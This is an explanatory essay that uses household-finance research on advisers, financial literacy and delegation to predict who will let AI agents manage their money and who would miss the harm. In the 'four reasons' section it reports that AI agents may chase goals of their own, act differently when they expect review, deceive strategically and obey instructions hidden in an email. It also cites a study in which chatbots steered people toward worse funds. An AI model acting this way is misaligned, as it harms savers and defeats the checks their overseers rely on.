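# Who hands decisions to AI agents, and what household finance predicts about the harms

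## What it means to hand a financial decision to someone else

Household finance is the branch of economics that studies how people save, borrow, insure and invest. Much of it concerns people who rely on brokers, fund managers or insurance salespeople to do this for them. The clients usually know less than the person they hire, and researchers have spent decades measuring who seeks help, what it costs and how often clients notice bad service. People can now also use AI agents, which are systems that take actions for a user as well as answer questions. The earlier research offers a way to predict who will trust these agents with money, and where that trust will go wrong.

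One in four members of Nest, a British workplace pension scheme with 14 million members, do not know how many pension pots they have, according to Professional Pensions' *Nest launches pension finder service for members* (2026). Suppose a 45-year-old in a similar muddle, with pots from three old jobs, tells an AI agent to combine them somewhere cheap and sensible. The agent finds the old accounts, picks a new provider, chooses a fund and submits the transfer forms. Some weeks later her phone shows a single balance of £60,000. She does not see the fund's yearly charge, the providers the agent passed over, or whether she lost a guarantee by leaving one of the old pots. This hypothetical case goes a step beyond the trading accounts described below, but each part of it resembles something people already do with human advisers.

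### Advice and delegation

The saver delegated the decision by letting the software make it and carry it out. She could instead have used the software only for information, by asking what each pot charges, then comparing them and acting herself. Or she could have used it for advice, by asking which provider to choose, weighing the answer and signing the forms herself.

A person who takes advice sees the recommendation before deciding and can say no. Delegation removes that step, so she has to go and look if she wants to know what happened, and she may have no particular reason to.

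In economics, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. A stockbroker, for example, is a client's agent. The AI industry uses the word more narrowly. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that decides for itself how to achieve what the user wants. The model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent by this definition. Neither is a robo-adviser, an older kind of software that manages a portfolio by rules its designers set in advance.

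Oversight is whatever a principal does to learn whether the agent acted as she wanted, and to correct it if it didn't. She can approve each step, watch the work, or read the record afterwards. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, sets out a scale of five human roles. An operator uses AI as a tool, for instance to summarize a product's terms. A collaborator plans together with it. A consultant supplies preferences but lets the system lead, perhaps in drawing up a plan to switch accounts. An approver signs off a transfer the system prepared. An observer sets limits beforehand and monitors the outcome.

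It is harder to classify people who approve each of an agent's actions. They formally make every decision, but Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. Its coding product now offers a single review of the whole plan instead. A saver who approves every transfer without reading it has effectively delegated the decision, much like a client who signs whatever a broker presents. The number of people who keep approvals switched on is therefore a poor measure of how many exercise oversight.

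### What AI agents can do with money in late 2026

At the end of September 2026, the American broker Robinhood opened trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. A customer chooses an OpenAI or Anthropic model and types instructions in plain English (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026). The instructions can be a single order, such as buying $200 of Ford stock, or a routine that checks the market every morning and trades when certain conditions hold. The agent trades from a separate account that the customer funds. By default, the customer must approve each trade, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*. Customers can turn this requirement off, but they are then responsible for any losses, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026). A Robinhood executive told The Information that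 early users have mostly used these accounts to experiment and have not moved their main savings there.

Since late August, Scalable Capital has let customers place real trades through ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, the first European bank to do so, according to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* (2026). In Canada, Wealthsimple's new assistant can help move money and place trades, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Wealthsimple launches AI banking assistant that can help move money, place trades* (2026).

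The largest American institutions have been more cautious. In one week of October, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said that outside agents may not move customers' money, though authorized connections may read balances. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) adds that JPMorgan is building its own service for moving cash. The ban protects customers from rogue software, but it also means that any automation of those accounts will probably come from a firm with products to sell.

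### What a principal needs to know

Whether someone can oversee an agent depends partly on financial literacy, meaning knowledge of basic ideas such as interest, inflation and diversification. Researchers usually measure it with three questions, which Annamaria Lusardi of Stanford and Olivia Mitchell of the Wharton School developed as benchmarks, as Stanford IFDM's *Big Three Q&A* explains. In substance, following Stanford IFDM's *The Big Three Explained*, they are:

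- You leave $100 for five years in an account that pays 2% a year. Will you have more than $102, exactly $102, or less? (More. The interest itself earns interest, and the total comes to $110.41.)
- Your account pays 1% a year and inflation is 2%. After a year, will the money buy more than it does today, the same, or less? (Less.)
- True or false: one company's stock usually gives a safer return than a stock mutual fund. (False. The fund typically holds many companies, so one company's bad year matters less.)

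Respondents can also answer "don't know", and many do. Lusardi and Streeter (2023), in *Financial literacy and financial wellbeing*, found that fewer than 30% of respondents in a national American survey got all three questions right. Younger people, women, Black and Hispanic Americans and people with little education were among the lowest scorers. *Financial literacy still low* (2023), a Conversable Economist blog post on their work, reports that 69% were correct on interest, 53% on inflation and 41% on diversification. Another 45% said they did not know the answer to the diversification question.

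The test is crude, and knowing these three answers would not equip anyone to vet a pension transfer. But each answer relates to a fault the saver might need to recognize. If the agent had left her savings in cash, she would need to understand inflation to see that a slowly rising balance can be losing value. If it had bought a single popular stock, she would need to understand diversification to object before the stock fell. And a small yearly charge looks harmless to someone who does not know how percentages compound.

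### Why results teach so little

Knowledge matters more because savers have trouble learning from how things turn out. Car repair poses a similar problem, since a driver whose car now runs still does not know whether it needed the new part. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality well even after receiving it and has to take it partly on trust.

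Much of what households buy from financial firms is like the car repair. The full effect of a pension decision made at 45 appears at retirement, when it is too late to choose differently. Policyholders discover the weaknesses of their insurance when they make a claim, and many go years without making one. Investment values change daily, but nearly all of the movement comes from the market, so clients can learn little about their adviser from it.

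Some arithmetic shows how bad the problem is. Suppose the agent chose a fund that charges 0.9% a year when an otherwise identical fund charged 0.4%. On £60,000 the difference is £300 in the first year. If the investments earn 5% a year before charges, it grows to about £13,500 over twenty years. Yet a fund with a good share of stocks can easily gain or lose 10%, or £6,000, in a single year. If yearly returns vary independently with standard deviation σ, their average over T years has a standard error of σ/√T. A yearly shortfall of g stands out from chance, by the usual rule of two standard errors, only when

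T = (2σ/g)².

With σ at 10% and g at 0.5%, T is 1,600 years. An agent that drained 2% a year would escape detection by this method for 100 years, even if the saver knew exactly what return to expect.

Comparing a portfolio with an identical but cheaper one cancels out the market's swings and makes the missing £300 plain within a year. The right comparison for judging harm or benefit is with what the client would have held without the adviser, her counterfactual portfolio. An app that displays only a balance doesn't show this portfolio, and in the saver's case it may be hard to reconstruct because the three old pots no longer exist.

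### Four reasons an agent may act badly

Suppose the fund was a poor choice. Misaligned behavior is any action by an AI agent that departs from what its principal wants or would approve, whatever the cause. The principal cannot tell the cause from the balance on the phone, and different causes call for different checks.

The agent may simply have made an error. Perhaps it misread a table of fees, or took "sensible" to mean cash. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns customers that agents can misinterpret instructions and act on outdated information, and makes the customer responsible for "ensuring the agent is operating as intended". The instructions may be at fault as well. Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025), in *The Next Wave Arrives*, a report from the American research group FinRegLab, point out that consumers may have no clear sense of their own goals or appetite for risk. Human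 advisers make errors too, and a second opinion will often catch them. (Attacks by outsiders fit awkwardly here. An agent that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in an email has made an error, though one that somebody planned.)

A mistaken belief is harder to correct. A human adviser who sincerely thinks that star managers beat the market will steer clients into expensive funds and may well buy them himself. A language model can learn the same mistaken belief from its training text and apply it to everyone who asks. Asking the adviser to check his work doesn't help, because he will judge it by the same belief. With AI, even a second opinion may not help if it comes from the same or a similar model. One adviser's mistake affects only his own clients, but Mills warns that shared reliance on similar models could produce correlated behavior across the financial system.

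An adviser may also have a conflict of interest, gaining from a choice that is worse for the client. Commissions have long created such conflicts for human advisers, and a seller can build them into software. Quick and colleagues imagine a loan-recommendation tool that favors costlier products because they pay higher referral fees, and a bank's budgeting app that never mentions a competitor. They also report criticism of existing apps that offer cash advances when a user's balance runs low, even when borrowing would leave the user worse off. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organization, likewise counts commercial influence among the risks of using AI for personal finance. Software may make this influence harder to see. Mills describes an interface that looks neutral but has been tuned by its owner for revenue, and that adapts its prompts to whatever works on each customer. Two customers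 who compared their experiences might find no common pattern, but a regulator with access to thousands of accounts might notice that the errors tend to favor the seller.

The remaining cause is a goal of the system's own that neither the user nor the seller chose. Developers train models toward measurable targets that stand in for what people want but can differ from it. Quick and colleagues give the example of an investment tool that, to maximize returns, drifts toward riskier holdings than the client asked for. They also cite some evidence that systems may perform differently when they expect a human to review the work, and they worry that agents could deceive strategically in pursuit of a goal. If so, an inspection could be falsely reassuring. They present this as a risk to prepare for and do not document savers losing money to it.

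The first three causes also apply to human advisers. Human advisers have aims of their own too, such as money or an easy life, but employers and courts have long experience with those aims and have built disclosure rules and audits around them. The seller of an AI agent cannot disclose a goal it does not know the agent has. The record of human advice is therefore a weaker guide to how often, or in what way, an AI agent will act badly because of such a goal. It is a better guide to how clients will behave, since a saver who checks only her balance will miss a bad fund whether an adviser chose it for the commission or an AI agent chose it because of a flaw in training.

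### Who delegates, and who would notice

Which people will let AI agents make consequential decisions for them, and which people would not notice an agent acting against their interests?

The people with the most to gain from handing over a financial decision may also be the least able to check it. Someone who doesn't understand funds benefits more from having an agent choose one than someone who could choose without help, but is less able to tell when the agent has chosen badly. Mills found demand for AI strongest where choices feel complex or high-stakes, as with pensions and investments, and people learn least from the results of these decisions. The review also predicts that people who only approve or observe a transaction will be less likely to spot poor treatment, because they are less directly involved in it.

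The overlap is probably not complete. Many knowledgeable people delegate to save time and could check the decisions if they wanted to. Some of those who know least may refuse to use the technology at all. In the survey for the review, respondents who said that nothing would encourage them to use AI for their finances were generally older and had lower incomes.

A consumer who fails to notice an agent's fault does not always end up worse off. Mills sees the main promise of these agents as good outcomes without the need for skill or constant attention from the consumer, and only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice. Without an agent, the saver with three pots might have lost track of one. Even a mediocre agent could leave her better off, depending on how poor her own choice would have been and how much money the agent could lose her before anyone checks.

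## Economic models of who delegates and who checks

A client who knows little about investing may hope that a knowledgeable adviser will make up for it. Economists have built several models of when that hope is reasonable. They specify what the client and the adviser each know and earn, then work out what a sensible person would do in either position. Their conclusions differ, mostly because the models rest on different assumptions about how suspicious the client is and whether she can switch advisers.

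### An adviser who is honest only with knowledgeable clients

*Financial Literacy and the Demand for Financial Advice* (Calcagno and Monticone, 2011) models an investor and an adviser who also sells the product he advises on. The risky product returns either a gain, u, or a loss, d, with equal probability, and its average return is positive. Cash returns nothing. The adviser knows which return is coming. The investor has only a private hint, which is right with probability π, between 0.5 and 1. This probability represents her financial literacy.

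Some invented numbers make the mechanism easier to follow. Let the gain be 20% and the loss 10%, and suppose that an investor with a π of 0.6 gets a bad hint. She sees a 60% chance of losing 10% and a 40% chance of gaining 20%, which averages out at +2%, so she buys anyway. Her hint is too weak to change her mind. An investor with a π of 0.8 who gets the same hint expects to lose 4%, and she stays in cash. The dividing line is the level of knowledge π₀ at which a bad hint leaves the investor indifferent:

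π₀ × d + (1 − π₀) × u = 0.

With these returns, π₀ is two-thirds.

The adviser earns a commission F if the client buys any amount. If he misstates the return, he pays a penalty of (u − d)², which stands for lawsuits and a damaged reputation. Calcagno and Monticone assume that the commission is larger than the penalty, though not so large that a small chance of a sale would justify a lie:

(u − d)² < F < (u − d)² / (1 − π₀).

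In the example the penalty is 0.09, and the commission can lie anywhere between 0.09 and 0.27. Say it is 0.15.

Now suppose the adviser knows that a loss is coming. The investor with a π of 0.6 will buy unless he warns her. Telling the truth would earn him nothing and lying earns him 0.15 − 0.09 = 0.06, so he lies. He recommends the product to her whatever he knows, which makes his recommendation worthless. A rational client in her position realizes this and won't pay any fee for it.

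When a loss is coming, the more knowledgeable investor's own hint will be bad four times out of five, and if she acts on it, his lie gains him nothing. A lie to her therefore earns him 0.2 × 0.15 − 0.09 = −0.06 on average, so he tells her the truth.

The adviser's honesty depends on the investor's willingness to overrule him. If she decided that advisers are always honest with people like her, and bought on his word despite her own unfavorable information, he would again profit from lying. Calcagno and Monticone assume that she keeps acting on her own information.

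The investor can also delegate by handing over her money before she hears any advice. The adviser then buys the risky product even when he knows it will fall, because the commission exceeds the penalty. An investor above the threshold π₀ never delegates, since she can learn the true return by asking and so avoid every loss. An investor below the threshold gains nothing from asking, so she either decides alone or delegates completely. Delegating gives her the full gain in good times, when she might have invested too little on her own, but an unnecessary loss in bad times. The model does not determine which option she prefers, because that depends on the size of the gain and the loss. Calcagno and Monticone found roughly this pattern among customers of a large Italian bank. The more financially literate customers were more likely to consult an adviser and less likely to delegate or decide alone.

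If the model is right, full delegation attracts people who cannot make use of advice. But the model assumes that they know how little they know and what the adviser earns. Calcagno and Monticone cite psychological research suggesting that people with little knowledge tend to overestimate how much they know. An investor who wrongly places herself above the threshold will ask for advice, get an uninformative recommendation and believe it.

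### Paying for peace of mind

People may also delegate because investing makes them nervous. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) explains why people keep hiring professional managers even though, after fees, they do worse on average than a fund that passively tracks the market. It compares a money manager to a family doctor, whose patients value his reassurance even when his treatment is routine.

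An investor in their model cares about her expected wealth, E(W), and dislikes variance in it, Var(W). With a given manager her satisfaction is

E(W) − (a/2) × Var(W),

where a is her anxiety about taking risk with that manager. Trust lowers a. On her own her anxiety is infinite, so she leaves everything in the bank. If a risky asset is expected to return R more than cash, with variance σ², and the manager charges a fee f, the share of her wealth she puts into it is

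x = (R − f) / (aσ²).

This example again uses illustrative values, an R of 6% and a σ of 20%. One manager charges 1.5%, and the investor's anxiety with him is 3, so she invests 37.5% of her wealth through him. She trusts a second manager less. He charges nothing, but her anxiety with him is 6, so she would invest only 25% through him. Her expected gain after fees is about 1.7% of her wealth with the first manager and 1.5% with the second. She prefers the first manager despite his fee, which is the right choice by her own standards.

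Two managers compete for clients, and half of the clients trust each one more. The parameter θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far trust in the two managers differs across clients. In equilibrium both charge

f = θ/(1 + θ) × R/2.

If everyone trusts both managers equally, θ is 0 and competition pushes the fee down to the cost of the service, which the model sets at zero. At the other extreme, θ is 1 and each manager keeps a quarter of the excess return, or 1.5% when R is 6%. The general level of anxiety, a, does not appear in the formula. A manager can charge a fee because his client would feel worse with someone else, however anxious she already is. The fee comes out of the return that the market pays anyone who bears the risk, so after fees she earns less than the market but more than she would have in the bank account she would otherwise have kept.

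Gennaioli and colleagues count her calm as a real benefit. They concede that some trust may be illusory, and argue that she may gain even then, because she gets access to higher returns. (Vishny disclosed that he holds a stake in a money management firm that he and Shleifer co-founded.)

When clients have mistaken beliefs about returns, both the fee and the amount they invest depend on Rₑ, the return they expect. A manager's profit from an asset is therefore proportional to Rₑ²/σ². If clients expect a fashionable asset to beat cash by 6% when it will really beat it by 2%, the manager earns nine times as much from it as he would if they knew the truth. He knows the truth and could steer them away, but he earns more by giving them what they want, which Gennaioli and colleagues call pandering.

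A manager might avoid pandering to protect his reputation, since clients who do badly may later think him unskilled. In an extension with a second round of investing, the two managers never both pander if clients have no personal attachment to either. If clients are completely attached, both managers pander when they are impatient enough, or when returns are so noisy that skill hardly shows, as is normal in investing. A client also can't easily detect pandering by looking at her investments, because they are exactly the ones she hoped to find.

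Germann, Loos and Weber (2018), in *Trust and Delegated Investing*, tested the idea that trust makes people bolder. Their 114 participants, nearly all students, began with a trust game in a laboratory at the University of Mannheim. A player can send some of her 100 tokens to a stranger, the experimenters triple whatever she sends, and the stranger chooses how much to return. A stranger who returns a lot has shown that he can be trusted with someone else's money.

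Each participant then divided 100 tokens between cash and a risky asset with an expected return of 6%. She did this separately through two "managers", who were other participants and had no influence on the asset. The screen showed her that both managers invested in the same asset, what each charged, and how much each had returned in the trust game. The more generous manager always charged 1.5% and the other 0.75%.

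Participants put 46% of their tokens into the risky asset through the expensive manager and 29% through the cheap one, although on the figures alone they should have taken less risk through the expensive one. When the two managers had been equally generous, participants put in 26% through the expensive manager and 33% through the cheap one. So they noticed fees, but a difference in trust outweighed them. Their expected return was also higher, at about 2.1% against 1.5%, as the theory implies. In a second task, with no money at stake, they said they would accept an average charge of 1.95% from a more trustworthy manager when the other charged 0.75%.

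The evidence shows what people did more clearly than why they did it. Afterwards, 66 of the 114 said they believed that more trustworthy managers could deliver better performance, although the screen had shown them identical assets. Half said they had wanted to reward generosity. Among those who said they had not, the gap shrank to about 9 points, which could be due to chance. The published version, by Germann, Mertes and colleagues (2025), reports that the findings hold up against such alternative explanations. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Trust vs fees*, the researchers added one experiment designed to minimize the desire to reward generosity and another in which participants judged managers from pictures. People still took more risk with the trusted manager when both managers charged the same.

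The 66 participants with the mistaken belief matter most for oversight, because they had the relevant figures and still judged the quality of a manager's product by how kindly he behaved in a game.

Investors can also lose this kind of trust. Weber and Dorn, in *Losing Trust in Money Doctors*, found that investors who had delegated all their stock investments to fund managers before the 2008 financial crisis were almost twice as likely to leave the stock market during the crisis as comparable people who held individual stocks.

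### Wary and naive customers

The clients in *Money Doctors* know what they are paying. Many real clients don't know what their adviser earns, because the company behind the product pays him. Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Financial Advice*, model an adviser who must recommend one of two products, A or B, each of which suits some people. After talking to a client, he puts the probability that A suits her at m. He earns a commission of F_A if she buys A and F_B if she buys B. An unsuitable sale costs him ρ, in conscience, complaints or lawsuits. Comparing his expected payoffs, he recommends A whenever m is above

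m* = 1/2 − (F_A − F_B)/(2ρ).

When commissions are equal, the cutoff is one-half, and the adviser recommends the product more likely to suit each client. Suppose instead that A pays him $300, B pays him $100 and an unsuitable sale costs him $500. The cutoff falls to 0.3, and he recommends A even to a client for whom B is twice as likely to be right. He can do this without lying about any fact, simply by resolving his doubts in favor of the larger commission.

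The damage depends on what the customer expects. A wary customer assumes the adviser earns commissions even if nobody discloses them. She gives the recommendation less weight and will pay less for the product, so its maker bears some of the cost of biased advice. A naive customer takes the recommendation at face value. Inderst and Ottaviani (2010), in *How (Not) to Pay for Advice*, show that companies exploit her by raising both the price of the product and the commission while charging nothing for the advice itself, so that it looks free to her. But commissions are not always harmful. In the version they published in 2012, a commission can give an adviser with wary customers a reason to find out which specialized product suits each of them.

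Wariness neither requires financial literacy nor follows from it. Someone can understand compound interest and never wonder who pays the adviser. Inderst and Ottaviani point out that when an industry changes its practices quickly, customers may be naive because they have had no time to adjust their expectations. Users of AI agents are in that position now, since the ways companies will make money from these agents are still taking shape.

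In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, customers also make the final decision themselves, so a wary customer can ignore a recommendation she distrusts. If she delegated the decision, the adviser would apply his skewed cutoff directly, and her suspicion would protect her only if it led her to check what he had bought.

### Why a poorly informed client may still choose a conflicted adviser

Chang and Szydlowski (2020) argue in *The Market for Conflicted Advice* that a poorly informed client may still be choosing sensibly when she hires an adviser with a conflict of interest, because she would do worse alone.

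In this model, advisers care nothing for the client's welfare and earn money only if she invests, and she knows this. But they have to compete for her, which they do by committing in advance to how much they will reveal. The 2017 version of the paper explains how this competition helps even clients who know very little. Every adviser wants the least-informed clients, because they are the easiest to persuade, and this gives those clients some bargaining power. They still receive worse information than knowledgeable clients do, but they gain more from it because they would otherwise rely on their own poor guess.

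Low returns among advised clients therefore do not prove that using an adviser was a mistake. A client acting alone might be too cautious and pass up good investments. With an adviser, she invests more often, including in some products she should have refused. Her average return can then be lower than that of people who invest for themselves, but she can still be better off than she would be without the adviser.

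Chang and Szydlowski also find that banning conflicted payments would give clients better information but leave them no better off, because advisers would charge higher direct fees that cancel out the benefit. Educating the least-informed clients, however, would help everyone. In a plain-language account, Chang stresses that they are not calling conflicts of interest a good thing.

The least-informed clients get something from Chang and Szydlowski's advisers because those advisers have rivals and can commit to a standard of candor. They get nothing from Calcagno and Monticone's adviser, who faces a client with nobody else to ask and can tell her anything once she has come to him. The assumption that advisers can commit to candor is weaker than the assumption that they have rivals. Inderst and Ottaviani doubt that companies can credibly disclose what they pay advisers unless a regulator makes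 them, because companies can always arrange side payments. A naive client also would not know to demand candor.

The argument also depends on how badly the client would do alone. Chalmers and Reuter, in *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better Than No Advice?*, found that when new members of a retirement plan could no longer use brokers, those most likely to have wanted one relied more on target-date funds, which set and adjust the mix of assets for the investor. A client with a decent default needs a conflicted adviser much less than a client who would otherwise guess.

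### When checking is worth the trouble

These models say a lot about choosing an adviser and little about supervising him afterwards. A simple inequality fills part of the gap. A client checks only if

p × q × L > c.

Here p is her estimate of the chance that something is wrong, q is the chance that a check would let her recognize the fault, L is the loss she could then recover, and c is the burden of the check in time, money and tedium.

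To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose Ruth and Tom each use an agent that has a 10% chance of making a $600 mistake, and both know this. A check costs either of them $10. Ruth understands investments fairly well and would recognize the mistake half the time, so a check is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $600 = $30 to her, and she checks. Tom would recognize it one time in ten, so a check is worth only $6 to him, and he doesn't check.

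Ruth still misses half of the mistakes when she checks, so her expected undetected loss is $30. Tom doesn't check, so his is the full $60. Checking would cost him $10 and reduce his expected loss only to $54, for a total of $64. Reminders to review his account would therefore make him worse off. If a check cost $5 instead, he would check, but he would still miss nine mistakes in ten.

Suppose Ruth comes to trust her agent, perhaps because it is friendly or a relative recommended it. She now puts the chance of a mistake at 2%, though it is still 10%. A check seems worth only 0.02 × 0.5 × $600 = $6 to her, so she stops checking, and her expected undetected loss rises to $60. Her knowledge of investments no longer protects her. She loses as much as Tom, but the causes differ, so she needs only a reason to check, while Tom needs something that can recognize the mistake for him.

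This can happen even if Ruth isn't gullible. Suppose that a faulty agent is faulty from the start, and that each check has an even chance of revealing the fault. After one clean check, she should lower her estimate from 10% to about 5%, and another check is still worth about $16 to her. After two clean checks, the estimate is below 3%, a third check is worth about $8, and she rationally stops. If the agent instead behaved well for its first few weeks and badly afterwards, she would already trust it when the faults began. Once she stops checking, she won't see any faults that could change her mind.

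The advisers in the earlier models respond to these factors. Calcagno and Monticone's adviser is honest exactly when the client's knowledge could expose him, so a high q lowers the real chance of a fault. If he learns that a client has stopped checking, he can safely treat her like an ignorant client. The naive customer in Inderst and Ottaviani's model has a p of zero, so she would not check however much she knew or however much money was at stake.

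### What changes when the adviser is software

All of these models describe human advisers, and five of their working assumptions change when the adviser is an AI system.

A general-purpose assistant earns no commission by default, and its maker ordinarily collects the same subscription whichever fund the user buys. If the commission F is zero, the adviser in Calcagno and Monticone's model has no reason to lie, so every client hears the truth, however little they know. That would overturn the model's prediction about who asks for advice, since people below the threshold would have the most to gain from it. But commissions are the only source of bad advice in that model, and software can also err, repeat a mistaken belief or pursue a goal nobody chose.

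A company can also reintroduce the conflict of interest with a line of instructions. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice between two index funds, one of which was certain to leave them worse off. A chatbot instructed to promote the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by 23.6 percentage points, and the same chatbot lowered that share by 29.3 points when instructed to promote the worse fund. Its influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's financial interest, so even people who had been told of the conflict behaved much like Inderst and Ottaviani's naive customers.

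An AI agent can serve one more client at almost no cost, but this need not make the service cheap. The managers in *Money Doctors* have no costs either and still charge up to a quarter of the excess return. Fees depend on whether people become attached to one assistant over another. Germann and Merkle (2023), in *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, found that young adults cared about returns and had no strong preference between a human fund manager and an algorithm, which suggests that software can win clients as readily as people can. They did not test loyalty to a particular brand. Low costs could also help clients by increasing the number of advisers. In Chang and Szydlowski's model, advisers reveal everything they know if they are all alike and outnumber their clients. Software can supply any number of advisers, but copies of one company's model do not compete with each other.

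One system can serve millions of people. Greubel and colleagues cite Bank of America's report that its assistant Erica, which does not use generative AI, had served nearly 50 million users by August 2025. A fault that cost each of them $6 would cost nearly $300 million in total. If checking cost $10, no single user would spend that to recover $6, so somebody has to check on behalf of all of them.

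Scale could also protect people like Tom, if the system has to treat everyone alike. In the earlier example with a commission of 0.15, suppose each client had a π of either 0.6 or 0.8 and the adviser had to give them all the same recommendation. Lying would stop paying once more than half of them had a π of 0.8, so the clients with a π of 0.6 would get honest advice too. But a system that can tell from a conversation how much each customer knows could be honest with the experts and mislead everyone else.

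Second opinions become easy to get. Tom could paste his statement into a different assistant for perhaps a dollar's worth of effort. If it caught the mistake half the time, his expected undetected loss would drop from $60 to $30 without his learning anything about investments. With so little effort required, even Ruth, with her 2% estimate, would find a check worthwhile. The benefit disappears if both assistants make the same mistake.

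Finally, software can keep a complete log of its decisions, while a human adviser's reasons mostly go unrecorded. With a log, someone can examine a decision months later and compare it with thousands of others. The log alone doesn't help Tom, who could not recognize the mistake in it any better than in his statement. An auditor or another program could, provided the log records the alternatives the agent passed over as well as the fund it bought.

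## Surveys and pension records on who relies on human advisers

Most surveys of financial advice ask only whether people have an adviser. A 2007 survey of customers of UniCredit, one of Italy's largest banks, also asked how much of the decision they left to the adviser. Calcagno and Monticone used the answers to test their model, in which people who know little about finance either delegate completely or decide without advice.

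The survey covered 1,686 customers who had at least €10,000 in the bank at the end of 2006. They were 55 years old on average, with personal incomes of about €50,000 a year. They answered eight questions on interest, inflation, diversification and the riskiness of various products. Those who held risky assets also chose the statement that best described how they invested.

| How the customer decides | Share of customers | Average score out of 8 | Change in likelihood per extra correct answer |
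|---|---|---|---|
| Decides alone, and the bank carries it out | 12.0% | 4.97 | −1.2 points |
| Has a plan and asks the adviser's opinion of it | 30.2% | 4.98 | −0.3 points (could be chance) |
| Considers the adviser's proposals, then decides | 38.0% | 5.09 | +3.7 points |
| Relies mainly on the adviser | 16.1% | 4.63 | −1.7 points |
| Lets the adviser decide everything | 3.7% | 4.30 | −0.5 points |

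The last column compares customers of similar age, education, income, wealth and trust in their adviser. On these figures, someone who gets six answers right is about 11 percentage points more likely to weigh the adviser's proposals before deciding than someone who gets three right, and about 7 points less likely to hand over most or all of the decision. That second gap is large, because only a fifth of customers hand over that much.

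Many people who delegate still know as much as people who don't. Customers who left everything to the adviser scored only about half a standard deviation below the average, and that group had few members, about 44.

Calcagno and Monticone found that customers who rated their own knowledge highly were more likely to decide alone, while those who scored highly on the test were less likely to. So customers who know little will tend to delegate if they realize it and to act without help if they don't. Customers with €150,000 to €250,000 were about 7 points more likely than those with less to rely mainly on the adviser, perhaps because they had more to manage.

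People might also learn about finance from their advisers, so the link between literacy and consulting could run the other way. To check, Calcagno and Monticone predicted each customer's literacy from the average literacy in her region and the years since she first traded a financial product. Neither should affect delegation except through literacy. Using only this predicted part of literacy, they still found that each additional correct answer made customers about 8 percentage points more likely to consider an adviser's proposals. Higher literacy still went with less delegation, but that effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The evidence is therefore stronger that knowledge leads people to consult advisers than that ignorance leads them to delegate.

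### Why the most knowledgeable investors ask less

Tang and Hu (2019), in *Financial literacy and the use of financial advice*, found a similar pattern among 2,000 Americans with investments outside their retirement accounts. About 41% made their own decisions, 42% consulted a broker or adviser first, and 17% delegated everything. The 2015 survey asked ten fairly hard questions about stocks, bonds and short selling, and the average respondent got fewer than five right.

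Investors in the middle of the range were the most likely to consult an adviser, while the likelihood of delegating fell as the number of correct answers rose. Among investors with fewer than five correct answers, each additional one raised the likelihood of consulting by 4.9 percentage points and lowered the likelihood of delegating by 2.9. Among those with five or more, each additional correct answer lowered the likelihood of consulting by 3.3 points and of delegating by 2.7, and raised the likelihood of investing alone by 6.

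When Tang and Hu fitted a single straight line to the whole sample, the estimated effect of literacy on consulting was almost exactly zero, because the rise and the fall canceled out. This probably explains some of the disagreement in earlier research over whether advice replaces knowledge or goes along with it.

Their explanation holds even if every adviser is honest. Suppose half of all advisers are good, and an investor can meet one before deciding whether to take his advice. If her impression of him is no more accurate than a coin toss, the meeting is a waste of time and she may as well delegate. If her impression is right 80% of the time, four out of five of the advisers she accepts will be good, so consulting is worth the effort. An expert can decide without an adviser and avoid the fee.

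Tang and Hu then left out investors who said they paid commissions, and the pattern barely changed. This matters for AI agents, because removing the commission may not bring in people who know little if they still can't tell a good adviser from a bad one. (The test is imperfect, since some investors may pay commissions without knowing it.)

### Who asks for advice at all

American surveys of the wider population show that advice mostly goes to people who are already doing well. *The demand for financial professionals' advice* (Robb, Babiarz and Woodyard, 2012) analyzed a 2009 survey of 28,146 adults, 53% of whom had asked a professional for financial advice in the previous five years. Each additional correct answer on a five-question test was associated with 13% higher odds of seeking advice on saving or investing, 10% higher odds for mortgages and loans, 6% for tax and 5% for insurance.

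Income made a bigger difference. Robb and colleagues estimate that the odds of seeking investment advice were nearly three times as high for people in households earning at least $150,000 as for otherwise similar people in households earning under $15,000. A postgraduate education nearly doubled the odds compared with a high school education or less.

Debt counseling was the exception. Each correct answer lowered the odds of using it by about 7%. People generally see a debt counselor because something has already gone wrong. Of those who had seen one, 58% had suffered a large unexpected drop in income in the past year, compared with 41% of the whole sample.

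In *Financial advice: A substitute for financial literacy?*, Collins (2012) also found that people with more income, education and financial literacy were the most likely to receive advice. According to a summary by NEFE, an American education foundation, Collins found the same exception for debt. Both papers used the same 2009 survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Neither paper separates people who listened to an adviser from people who let the adviser decide.

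Some of this pattern may come from the advisers. Robb and colleagues suggest that firms seek knowledgeable and confident customers. *How financial literacy shapes the demand for financial advice at older ages* (Kim, Maurer and Mitchell, 2021) reports that many advisers who charge fees turn away anyone with less than $200,000 to invest. A poor household without an adviser may have wanted one but found none willing to serve it. An AI agent costs very little to offer to such a household, so the income gap among human advisers' clients is a doubtful guide to who will use AI agents.

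In France, about half of households got their financial information mainly from a bank or an independent adviser. *Why Financial Advice Cannot Substitute for Financial Literacy* (Debbich, 2015) found that the likelihood of asking for advice there never fell as literacy rose. That seems to conflict with Tang and Hu's result, but Debbich's 2011 survey measured literacy with only three basic questions. In the American data, only people who knew enough to manage without an adviser asked for advice less, and three basic questions can't separate them from people who know a fair amount.

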